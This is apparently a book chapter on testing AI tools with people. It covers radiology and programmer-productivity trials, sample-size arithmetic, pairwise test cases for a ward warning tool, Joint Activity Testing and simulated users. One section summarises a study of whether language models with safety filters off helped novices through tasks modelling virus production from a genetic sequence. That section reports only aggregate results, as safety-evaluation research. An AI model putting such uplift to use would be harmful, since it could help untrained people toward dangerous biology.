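Research on radiologists doesn't support the idea that AI always helps novices most. If that were true, a tester could recruit whoever was available and adjust the result. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI, for 15 kinds of finding. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, and the researchers measured how far it was from a reference probability on a scale of 0 to 100.

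Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their average error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would gain. When Yu and colleagues combined the three in one model, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. The AI's accuracy mattered more, with radiologists gaining less where its errors were larger, both overall and for half of the individual findings.

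Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either, although a careless analysis would have suggested that they did. Someone who misreads an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better on it next time, with or without help. If an analysis uses the same reading both to judge skill and as the baseline for measuring improvement, the recovery from bad luck looks like a benefit of AI. Yu and colleagues ran the analysis this way on purpose, and each extra point of unassisted error appeared to add roughly a third of a point of benefit. When they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. A ward tester who wants to know whether weaker nurses gain more should split the simulated patients in the same way.

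Smaller studies and reviews report mixed results. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, correct diagnoses rose only from 181 to 188 out of 240 with AI, a difference that could be due to chance, and readers with little experience gained the most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. Another meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that juniors using AI still performed worse than seniors using AI after adjusting for the type of scan. This result compares their performance with AI, not how much they improved, so juniors could still have gained more than seniors.

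Yu's results are compatible with the mammography experiment because the two studies measured different things. Very experienced readers can be better at rejecting wrong suggestions yet gain no more overall than less experienced readers, because they also benefit less from correct ones. A test therefore needs both experienced and inexperienced participants, and each group must see both correct and incorrect outputs.

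Using AI can even slow experts down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

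The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, which fits Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Perhaps an expert in familiar code recognises the solution at once, so describing the problem to a machine and checking its answer is extra work. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for this and for four other causes, including unreliable AI output, but the trial was too small to separate them. They cautioned that people working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot.

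The slowdown finding is from early 2025 and is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original programmers returned, and AI cut their task time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4% (from 15% less time to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, puts the overall speedup at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

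METR considers these results unreliable and the true gain probably larger, because of who took part. The keenest users of a popular tool are the hardest people to recruit for a comparison without it, and more programmers now refused to join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

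### When the novice is the person of concern

Tests usually recruit novices to see whether they can use a product well, but a safety test may recruit them to find out whether AI would let an untrained person do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spend up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. Participants had no human guidance, because the untrained person they represented would have no teacher.

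Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

The participants' requests for materials show how wrong outputs affect users who can't spot them. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Participants with AI made their first requests sooner than the others but asked for the right materials no more often. An experienced biologist might have caught the mistakes, so would have been the wrong participant for this test.

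By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A test therefore needs the right task as well as the right kind of participant.

A tester worried about misuse also reads the uncertainty differently from a buyer, looking at how large the benefit could be rather than whether it could be nil. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The upper end of that range matters for safety. The estimate comes from mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best, and from participants who were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. A determined adult with no scientific education might do worse, or might keep going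 for longer than the study's eight weeks.

### Typical users and golden crews

Military testers sometimes call a hand-picked team a "golden crew". The legal requirement to test with typical users is meant to exclude such teams, but testers still use them, often without meaning to deceive anyone. A ward manager asked to release four nurses for a trial will naturally think of the four who are good with computers.

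Going by the mammography figures, a test group of only very experienced readers would correct 45.5% of the wrong suggestions, while a department with equal numbers from the three experience levels would correct about 30%. A hospital that relied on the test group's figure would expect about 55 uncorrected errors per hundred wrong suggestions but get about 70.

A golden crew can also make a tool look worse than it is. METR's first group were experts in their own code, which was part of the reason AI slowed them down. Because the bias can go either way, no standard correction will remove it. A golden crew is still useful early in development, because if a hospital's best nurses can't make the tool work, there is little point in trying it with everyone else.

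Dropout can leave an ordinary sample with unusually persistent participants. In Hong and colleagues' study, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Excluding them raised the success rate for growing cells to 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and made the difference statistically significant. Hong and colleagues reported results both with and without these 25 people. The narrower result is worth reporting because it describes people who persist, but the main result should include everyone who started.

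The tester can start from the workflow analysis to find typical users. A sample of 20 people who take vital signs would have ten registered nurses, six healthcare assistants and four students to match the shares Hope and colleagues found. The tester then draws names at random from the rota, including nights and agency shifts, and records who declines and why. If agency nurses work 5% of shifts, a sample of 20 would include one, which is too few to learn about a group that may be at high risk of error. The tester can instead recruit six agency nurses, report their results separately and give them a weight of 5% in the overall figure.

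### Training, and testing again after practice

Participants should get the same training as users will, at the same length and from the same kind of trainer. If the hospital plans a half-hour briefing from a ward sister, giving participants a day with the developer's engineers also creates a golden crew. Helmer and colleagues say a test has to cover users' training and their understanding of the system. Hong's participants all had four hours of training with language models before they were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the training itself couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Becker and colleagues gave programmers a live session and checked that each could use the main tool on their own code, so not knowing how to use it couldn't explain a poor result.

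The content of training matters as much as its length because it shapes the user's mental model, which is their beliefs about what the system can do and when it fails. The radiologists in Yu's study saw sample outputs from the actual AI before they began. But if a tool is 95% accurate, ten randomly chosen examples will contain no mistakes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Most trainees would then see only correct outputs at first, as in the procedure Dratsch and colleagues used to build trust. Trainers should deliberately include some typical errors and say how often they occur. After the briefing, a tester can check the mental model by asking each nurse what the tool would do in a specific case, such as a patient whose last reading is three hours old.

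Mental models change with use, but they don't always become more accurate. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong's trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's first group showed no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with the main tool.

A test on the first day therefore measures beginners, and the tester needs to run another once people are used to the tool. How long to wait depends on how often they see errors. If a nurse gets four alerts a shift and one in twenty is wrong, she will see about one wrong alert every five shifts. After a month of full-time work she may have seen only three or four, which gives her little chance to learn what the errors look like. With a tool that is wrong half the time, a week would probably be enough.

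The second test should also include some new users. In METR's first trial, the 16 programmers took 19% longer with AI, and in the second, the ten who returned took an estimated 18% less time. Those ten had gained experience, but the tools had also improved and the other six were missing, so nobody can say how much of the change came from practice. If practised nurses and newly briefed ones use the same version on the same day, the difference in their results gives a fair estimate of the effect of practice, as long as the groups are otherwise alike.

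### How many people

In one of their first studies together, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, how many cases they would choose for various experiments. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, and Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate the number instead.

Suppose that 20 nurses each judge 15 simulated patients. That makes 300 judgements, but a cautious nurse will be cautious about most of her 15 patients, so each further judgement from her adds less than one from somebody new. The within-person correlation, ρ, expresses how alike one person's judgements are. At 0 they are no more alike than judgements from different people, and at 1 they are all the same. With *m* cases per person,

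design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8, so the 300 judgements carry as much information as about 79 independent ones.

If 240 of the 300 judgements are right, a tester who ignores the correlation will report 80%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. The correct margin is about 8.8 points. A hospital that wanted to be confident of at least 75% accuracy would wrongly conclude from the smaller margin that the test had shown it.

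| Nurses | Patients each | Judgements | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Worth in independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 3.8 | 79 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 6.8 | 88 |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 3.8 | 158 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 1.8 | 167 |

Doubling the number of nurses doubles the information, but doubling the number of patients each nurse judges adds little. Twenty nurses provide at most as much information as 20/0.2 = 100 independent judgements, however many patients they judge. Testing 60 nurses for half an hour each may therefore be better than testing 20 for a morning, if the hospital can brief that many.

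The tester has to estimate ρ from a pilot or similar studies. If ρ is 0.05, the original 300 judgements are equivalent to 176 independent ones, but if it is 0.4, to only 45. It is sensible to plan with a pessimistically high estimate.

The calculation applies to a single average, such as the share of correct decisions with the tool. Having each nurse work both with and without the tool is often a more efficient way to measure the difference it makes. Her general caution then affects her decisions in both conditions and largely cancels out, leaving the variation in how much the tool helps different nurses. This design works when the effect of AI on one case doesn't carry over to the next. It wouldn't have worked for Hong's novices, who couldn't unlearn a laboratory technique, so that trial assigned each person to only one condition.

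In the aneurysm study, nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. The study counted this as 360 readings, more than its power calculation required. Because the same radiologists read the same scans both ways, the comparison is stronger than the design effect alone would suggest. But the finding that very experienced readers ignored false alarms comes from 30 readings in each condition, apparently by three people, and three others might have behaved differently.

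The test also needs a variety of cases. If all 20 nurses judge the same 15 patients and one of those patients is unusually confusing, that patient affects every nurse's results, and recruiting more nurses won't fix it. Yu and colleagues spread 324 patients across their radiologists, each of whom read 60. A ward tester could write 60 simulated patients and give each nurse a different set of 15, so that about five nurses judge each patient.

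## Building test cases and running them in simulation

Test cases should include the conditions that the workflow and interdependence analyses identified, such as late readings and unavailable help. A tester learns little from sixty simulated patients if they all get worse on a quiet afternoon with a full team on the ward. Both new and experienced nurses should work through the cases. Nobody can run every combination, so the tester picks a few factors, gives each a few levels and chooses which combinations to run.

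### Twelve cases out of ninety-six

Five factors would be reasonable for the invented ward.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Tool's output | Correct alert, correct silence, false alarm, miss |
| Workload | Low, medium or high, set by the nurse's other jobs and interruptions |
| Nurse's experience | Experienced on this ward, or new to it |
| Data delay | Staff enter readings at once, or 40 minutes late |
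| Staffing | Full, or one healthcare assistant short |

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. Running each combination once in a simulated ward, at 20 minutes per run, would take 32 hours.

Software testers have the same problem with settings and inputs. Many use pairwise testing, in which they choose a set of cases where every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. Four tests cover every pair, while testing every combination would take eight. The ward needs at least twelve cases, because output and workload have 4 × 3 = 12 combinations and each case can contain only one. Twelve cases are also enough, as this set shows.

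| Case | Tool's output | Workload | Nurse | Readings | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct alert | Low | Experienced | At once | Short |
| 2 | Correct alert | Medium | New | At once | Full |
| 3 | Correct alert | High | Experienced | Late | Full |
| 4 | Correct silence | Low | New | Late | Full |
| 5 | Correct silence | Medium | Experienced | At once | Short |
| 6 | Correct silence | High | New | At once | Short |
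| 7 | False alarm | Low | Experienced | Late | Full |
| 8 | False alarm | Medium | New | Late | Full |
| 9 | False alarm | High | New | At once | Short |
| 10 | Miss | Low | New | At once | Short |
| 11 | Miss | Medium | Experienced | Late | Short |
| 12 | Miss | High | Experienced | Late | Full |

The argument for testing so few combinations comes from past software failures, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures required three or more, and almost none required more than six. NIST still considers testing pairs insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance matters.

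LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a medical device fault that pairwise testing would probably have missed. The fault appeared only when the device had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

The twelve ward cases have the same weakness. They cover all 66 pairs of levels but only 101 of the 164 possible combinations of three. For example, no case has the tool missing a decline while a new nurse is working with late readings, although any two of those conditions occur together in at least one case. Covering every combination of three would take at least 24 cases. Keeping the twelve and adding by hand the combinations that worried nurses in the interviews takes less work.

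The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for AI systems that answer questions about pictures. Suppose the ward tester replaces "tool's output" with two factors: whether the patient is deteriorating, and whether the tool sends an alert. There are still 96 combinations, and eight cases can now cover every pair. But a miss is now itself a pair (a deteriorating patient and no alert), so the smaller set no longer has to include a miss at each level of workload. The eight cases leave out at least four of the twelve combinations of output and workload.

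*M$^3$-Test* therefore judges a set of cases by the failures it exposes, and not by coverage alone. This seems right for a ward too, since *TestifAI* (2026) points out that the coverage approach assumes most failures involve only a few factors. NIST's evidence for that assumption concerns software, but a nurse can fail because of five small things at once.

People also differ from software in that they don't fail every time. If a combination causes nurses to miss a decline 30% of the time, a single run has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes nine different nurses to raise the chance above 95% (1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96). The twelve cases therefore need 108 runs, which nine experienced nurses and nine new ones could complete by doing six cases each. All 96 combinations would need 864 runs. The 108 runs will find large problems but won't measure precisely how much each factor contributes.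 To measure that, the tester needs the matched cases, with and without a disruption, described in the interdependence analysis.

### Grading the wrong outputs

Half of the twelve cases contain a wrong output, but the labels "miss" and "false alarm" don't show how wrong it is. For a patient who will need intensive care within the hour, the tool might show a risk of 45%, 20% or 2%. A nurse might dismiss the 45% and believe the 2%, or she might find 2% so implausible given the patient's racing pulse that she ignores the tool altogether. To find out which, the tester has to try several degrees of error on similar patients.

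Joint Activity Testing, a method from Ohio State University, makes this its main principle. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes how the tester measures how well people and machine perform together as the challenge rises, then uses the trend to anticipate situations outside the test set. Suppose teams using one tool handle 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of patients correctly at four rising levels of tool error, and teams using another handle 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. Both average 87.5%. A hospital that expects some errors worse than any in the test should prefer the first tool, although how either would do beyond the tested range is still a guess.

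If half of the outputs in a session are wrong, nurses will soon notice and stop trusting the tool, which they might not do on a ward where it is usually right. The tester can avoid this by including ordinary patients for whom the tool is correct. If six wrong outputs are to make up only 10% of the total, the tester needs 54 correct ones. That is more than most nurses can get through in a morning, so the tester may have to give each nurse only one or two of the errors. The tester can then put the results for correct and wrong outputs into the earlier formula for joint performance, weighted by how often the tool errs in use.

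### Decisions, time, recovery and awareness

A tester should record which patients the nurse visited, whom she called, and when. Response times should be measured from the first sign of decline available in the simulation. If they are measured from the alert, cases where the system gave no alert have no starting time and are left out of the results.

Recovery is how long the nurse takes to correct her mistake after acting on a wrong output. Suppose the tool marks a patient as low risk at 02:00, a reading that contradicts it arrives at 02:10, and the nurse goes back to the patient at 02:35. Her recovery took 25 minutes, measured from the contradicting reading. Some nurses won't have recovered when the session ends, and the tester should report how many, because an average of only the completed recoveries would leave out the worst cases.

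A nurse can also do well by luck, or because what she failed to notice didn't matter on that shift. Testers therefore measure situation awareness, which is how well she perceives, understands and predicts the things that goal-directed task analysis identifies. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reviews ways to measure it. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon on testing.

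The easiest way to measure situational awareness is to ask people to rate their own afterwards. The Situational Awareness Rating Technique, a popular questionnaire, asks operators how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to spare. Its scores predict performance only weakly, and a meta-analysis suggests that they don't predict how well people answer factual questions about the situation. Critics say it mostly measures workload. A nurse who has missed something important has no reason to give herself a lower rating, because she doesn't know she missed it.

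Asking factual questions works better. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester freezes the simulation at random moments, hides the displays and asks the operator what is going on. The score is the share of correct answers. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running. The operator hears that a question is waiting and takes it during a lull, and the score depends on how quickly they answer correctly. Green and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found both methods reliable and about equally good at predicting performance.

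The tester draws the questions from the goal-directed task analysis. On the ward, the tester might ask when anyone last took a reading from the man in bed six, which patient is furthest from their own normal values, and who is most likely to need a doctor within the hour. The tester can mark the answers because the simulation's script determines which ones are correct.

Green and colleagues recount an experiment by Endsley in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. The same effect is worth checking for with a warning tool, and measuring how fast staff respond to alerts wouldn't reveal it. Questions about the situation could, but they interrupt the work, so they suit simulators better than working wards. They may also give hints, since a nurse who has just been asked about bed six will probably look at bed six. Running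 some sessions without questions would show whether this matters.

### The nurse experiment

The largest published use of Joint Activity Testing concerns almost the same tool as the invented one. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and also described it that year in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive care cases each, as if monitoring patients remotely, and to rate their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

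Participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The help from the AI came in four versions:

- none
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the prediction and the annotations together

The AI was accurate in some cases, mediocre in others and badly wrong in others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

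The loss is measured against how well participants told the two groups of patients apart without help, so it can exceed 100%. Suppose that without help they would rate emergencies at 7 and other patients at 4, a gap of three points. A loss of 100% would reduce the gap to zero, and a loss of 120% would reduce it to −0.6, meaning that participants would worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

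An average would have hidden this. If a tool was at its best in 90% of cases and at its worst in 10%, its average gain would be about 43%, using the middle of each range. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the tool could reverse nurses' judgement of an emergency.

Adding explanatory annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the AI's prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it "swept everything else away". Explanations might help if a different design made the evidence more prominent, but a hospital shouldn't count on them as a safeguard until it has tested them with wrong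 predictions.

The AI also made participants worse at some cases that people found easy without it. The algorithm struggled with these cases, so participants might have corrected its errors. Instead, they consistently got an easy case wrong when it came with a misleading prediction. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell when the AI was right.

After introducing the two groups, AI Frontiers calls them all "nurses", although 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. Students suit this kind of test because they made a sample of 462 possible, when the same laboratory usually manages 20 to 30, and because they will soon be using such tools. The analysis also accounted for differences in clinical experience. But the 12 licensed nurses gave only 120 ratings. With the within-person correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, those are equivalent to about 43 independent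 ratings across four versions of the tool, which is too few to tell how experienced nurses respond to a bad prediction.

Other research suggests that they might resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence of this bias came from paid online workers doing tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in. The four studies that found no such bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak signs of it. Nursing students doing a course activity fall somewhere between those groups. However, even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment followed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

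The experiment could also understate the problem. Its participants could disagree with the AI by choosing a different number, but a ward nurse who doubts a reassuring score has to walk to the bed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A simulated ward should therefore put some distance between the nurse and the patient.

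Morey, Rayo and Woods developed the method they recommend, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* lists among the university's technologies. They also built the tools in the experiment, so the percentages don't describe any product on sale. Still, they sensibly warn that fixing the case that failed can introduce new weaknesses, and that no test finds every weakness. A tester who accepts this will rerun the whole set of cases after each fix and work on helping nurses recover from errors nobody predicted.

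### Who decides, and on which map

The nurse experiment varied what the tool displayed but left the decision with the person. A computer model of bomb search also varied who made the decision. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) presents a version in which a drone scans the roads ahead of an unmanned ground vehicle. A human or an AI judges whether each road is clear of mines, and a human or an AI then chooses the route. The AI is fast, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain. The human is slower but more consistent.

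*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, an earlier set of slides by Singh and Szajnfarber, gives times for a small map. The AI takes one minute to assess a stretch of road, and the human takes 30 minutes. The vehicle needs 20 minutes to drive each stretch, plus 40 if there is a mine to clear.

| Who assesses the roads | Average time | Mines |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | None in 80% of runs, one in 18.4%, two in 1.6% |
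| AI, with a human who can take over doubtful cases | 101.8 minutes | None |
| Human alone | 137 or 212 minutes (the slides give both) | None |

On this map, having a human take over only the doubtful cases eliminated encounters with mines but added about 26 minutes. Which design is faster depends on the surroundings. The AI alone takes 67 minutes when it meets no mines, and it meets an average of 0.216 mines per run. If clearing a mine took three hours instead of 40 minutes, the AI alone would average 67 + 0.216 × 180 ≈ 106 minutes, and the design with the human would be both faster and safer.

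The 2025 study modelled about ten ways of dividing the work and varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines and the confidence of human and AI. The AI's technical performance stayed the same throughout. The division of work, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping mine density and confidence the same greatly changed how some designs performed relative to others. The mixed designs' performance did not always fall between that of the human alone and the AI alone, so testing only those two extremes would not have shown the full range of results.

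A hospital could similarly have the tool advise the nurse, or have it call the response team itself unless she cancels the call within two minutes. A ranking of these designs from a ten-bed simulation may not hold on a thirty-bed ward.

Singh and Szajnfarber's bomb search used simulated operators instead of people. The operators followed written rules, for example that the threshold for accepting the AI's judgement falls a little after each correct call and rises by 20% after a mine. The researchers had to choose that 20%, and some designs were sensitive to changes in trust. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, therefore recommends using such models to decide which designs to test with people. The models can narrow ten designs to two or three in an afternoon, but they shouldn't be used to choose the final one.

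### Simulated users

Singh's operators are a simple example of simulated users, programs that stand in for people in a test. They cost little, don't tire and can run all 96 ward combinations overnight. They can also be used where an experiment on people would be unethical. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) used rule-based agents to explore how relying on AI might erode skill, without putting anyone's skills at risk. Its agents lost ability through disuse because the model included a rule that they would. The simulation could therefore test whether the proposed measures would detect such a loss, but it isn't evidence that nurses would lose skill.

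Cognitive models are a more ambitious approach, meant to reproduce how people perceive, remember and decide. The synthetic pilot in the drone crews came from this kind of modelling, and tests with it showed that crews can achieve similar mission scores despite poorer coordination. *Performance measures and sim-to-real gap assessment* (Mai, Julius and Mishra, 2025) proposes checking how well behaviour programmed from such models matches that of real participants. Anyone using a cognitive model as a test subject ought to do this check first.

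Most recent work uses language models to play the user. For example, a developer of a medical chatbot can have a language model describe symptoms to the chatbot thousands of times. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the best check so far on whether these simulated users behave like people. The researchers used a standard test of AI customer service agents, in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users.

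For each behaviour they counted, such as polite wording or signs of frustration, they compared the simulator's figure *M* with the human figure *H*:

score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

If people showed frustration in 20% of messages and the simulator did in 5%, the simulator would score 40. The overall index averages six scores, for communication style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reaction to errors, success rates and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another.

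The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all the relevant information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without objecting. This created an "easy mode" in which agents succeeded more often than they did with people. It would be especially misleading for the medical chatbots in the Oxford trial, because a simulated patient who mentions the stiff neck unprompted doesn't have the difficulty that real users had. The simulators also overrated the agents, and GPT-5.1's ratings of overall quality were too high by 18% of the scale.

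Some simulators did much better at predicting how often the agent would succeed. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while its rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1. So a simulated user can behave quite unlike a person and still give a usable estimate of the success rate, at least for booking flights. Other simulators were off by up to 22 points, and a tester needs human data to tell which simulators are accurate.

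The models in the comparison are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may be more convincing. But outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, and four models trained specifically for the role scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Training a model to be helpful may make it a less realistic customer, since real customers are often vague and annoyed. The human baseline is also flawed, because the 451 people were acting out instructions and had no real flight at stake.

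Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *SimulatorArena*. They used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, and gave simulators profiles of users that included their background and how they write. The simulators' ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is good enough to drop the worst of a dozen prototypes, but the simulators could easily rank two of similar quality in the wrong order. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, a smaller study with 30 people, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating participants accurately.

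Some studies have treated consistency as a strength in a simulated user. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reported that its simulated patient tracked human behaviour better than other simulators and gave more consistent scores than human actors. Consistency helps when comparing two chatbots under identical conditions, but it is a fault in a test meant to find the patients who confuse the chatbot, because those patients are unusual. Anyone validating a simulator should therefore compare both the average and the spread of its answers with those of people, as one of the checks listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) does.

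For the ward, a language model could reasonably play the doctor on the telephone who is slow to come, or a relative asking for news. It would be a poor substitute for the nurse, because a program that reads a description of a busy shift and states what it would do has not had to leave one patient to reach another. A tester might still run the 96 combinations with simulated nurses and add any that cause failures to the twelve for real nurses to try. A lack of failures with simulated nurses is not a reason to leave a combination out of the tests with real ones.

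### Choosing a simulator, and its limits

With human participants, the tester still has to decide how lifelike the simulated ward should be. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, compare simulators by how much team members depend on one another, how closely the task resembles the real one, and how sophisticated the simulated agents can be. They consider dependence the most important. A cooking game might be enough for a study of trust in general, but testing a specific product for a specific use may require a simulator that rates high on all three. For the warning tool, the simulation would need patients whose condition responds to what nurses do, and an assistant who may or may not mention that a patient looks grey.

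Even a very good simulated ward has no real stakes, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. A nurse whose patient could die may check the tool more carefully than a test participant would, or she may follow it because she would have to justify overruling it. Other people can also put pressure on the nurse. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was hearing an ambulance crew's report when the system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told him to get the patient into a room immediately. A test in which each nurse sits alone with a screen omits this pressure, although an actor could play the charge nurse.

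Fatigue is harder to simulate. The tester should recruit nurses at the end of a night shift, but a two-hour session can't reproduce the effect of working a fourth night in a row or of hearing several hundred false alarms since the spring. Speeding up the alarms to compensate would also change the workload.

The tester also writes the cases, so they contain only uses that somebody thought of. They could miss nurses using the tool's score to decide which patients can safely sleep through a reading, or managers using it to decide which ward can spare an assistant. Giving participants the tool for a whole simulated shift, with no instructions about when to consult it, may reveal a few such uses. Others will appear only after months on a real ward, such as the way staff interviewed in 2019 used a device setting to silence overdue warnings.

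## Field exercises and wargames

In a field exercise, the people, equipment and surroundings are real and the organisers stage the events. A hospital could close one end of a ward for an evening, put actors in the beds and have the night staff look after them using their usual phones. In a wargame, the decisions are real, but rules, umpires or software work out the consequences. The hospital's managers might sit round a table, hear that the warning tool has flagged forty patients on the same night, and argue over where to send the response team before an umpire tells them which patients survived.

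### What each can answer

Nagy (2022), in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, quotes the analyst Peter Perla's 1987 definition of a wargame, in which players on opposing sides influence the course of events and the game "does not involve the activities of actual military forces". Perla thought wargames were most useful for exploring human factors that other kinds of analysis leave out. Nagy adds that exercises tend to be expensive and to follow a scripted timeline.

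| Question | Field exercise | Wargame |
|---|---|---|
| Does the alert reach a phone behind two fire doors? | Yes | No, the umpire has to assume an answer |
| How long does a nurse take to reach the bed? | Yes, for the staff and cases in the exercise | No, for the same reason |
| What do managers do when three wards want the same team? | Perhaps once in an evening | Yes, several times with different facts |
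| How might an opponent exploit the AI? | Yes, within the safety rules | It can suggest ways, but not how often they would work |
| How often will the AI fail over a year? | Only roughly | No |

Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, wants AI planning tools to learn from both wargames and live tests. Wargames would supply moves and countermoves, live tests would show what the equipment can do, and the test results would be used to correct the next wargame. The same exchange would help a hospital. If the managers' game assumes that a nurse reaches the bed in three minutes, but she takes nine in the exercise, they should play the game again with nine.

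### Adding an AI test to an exercise

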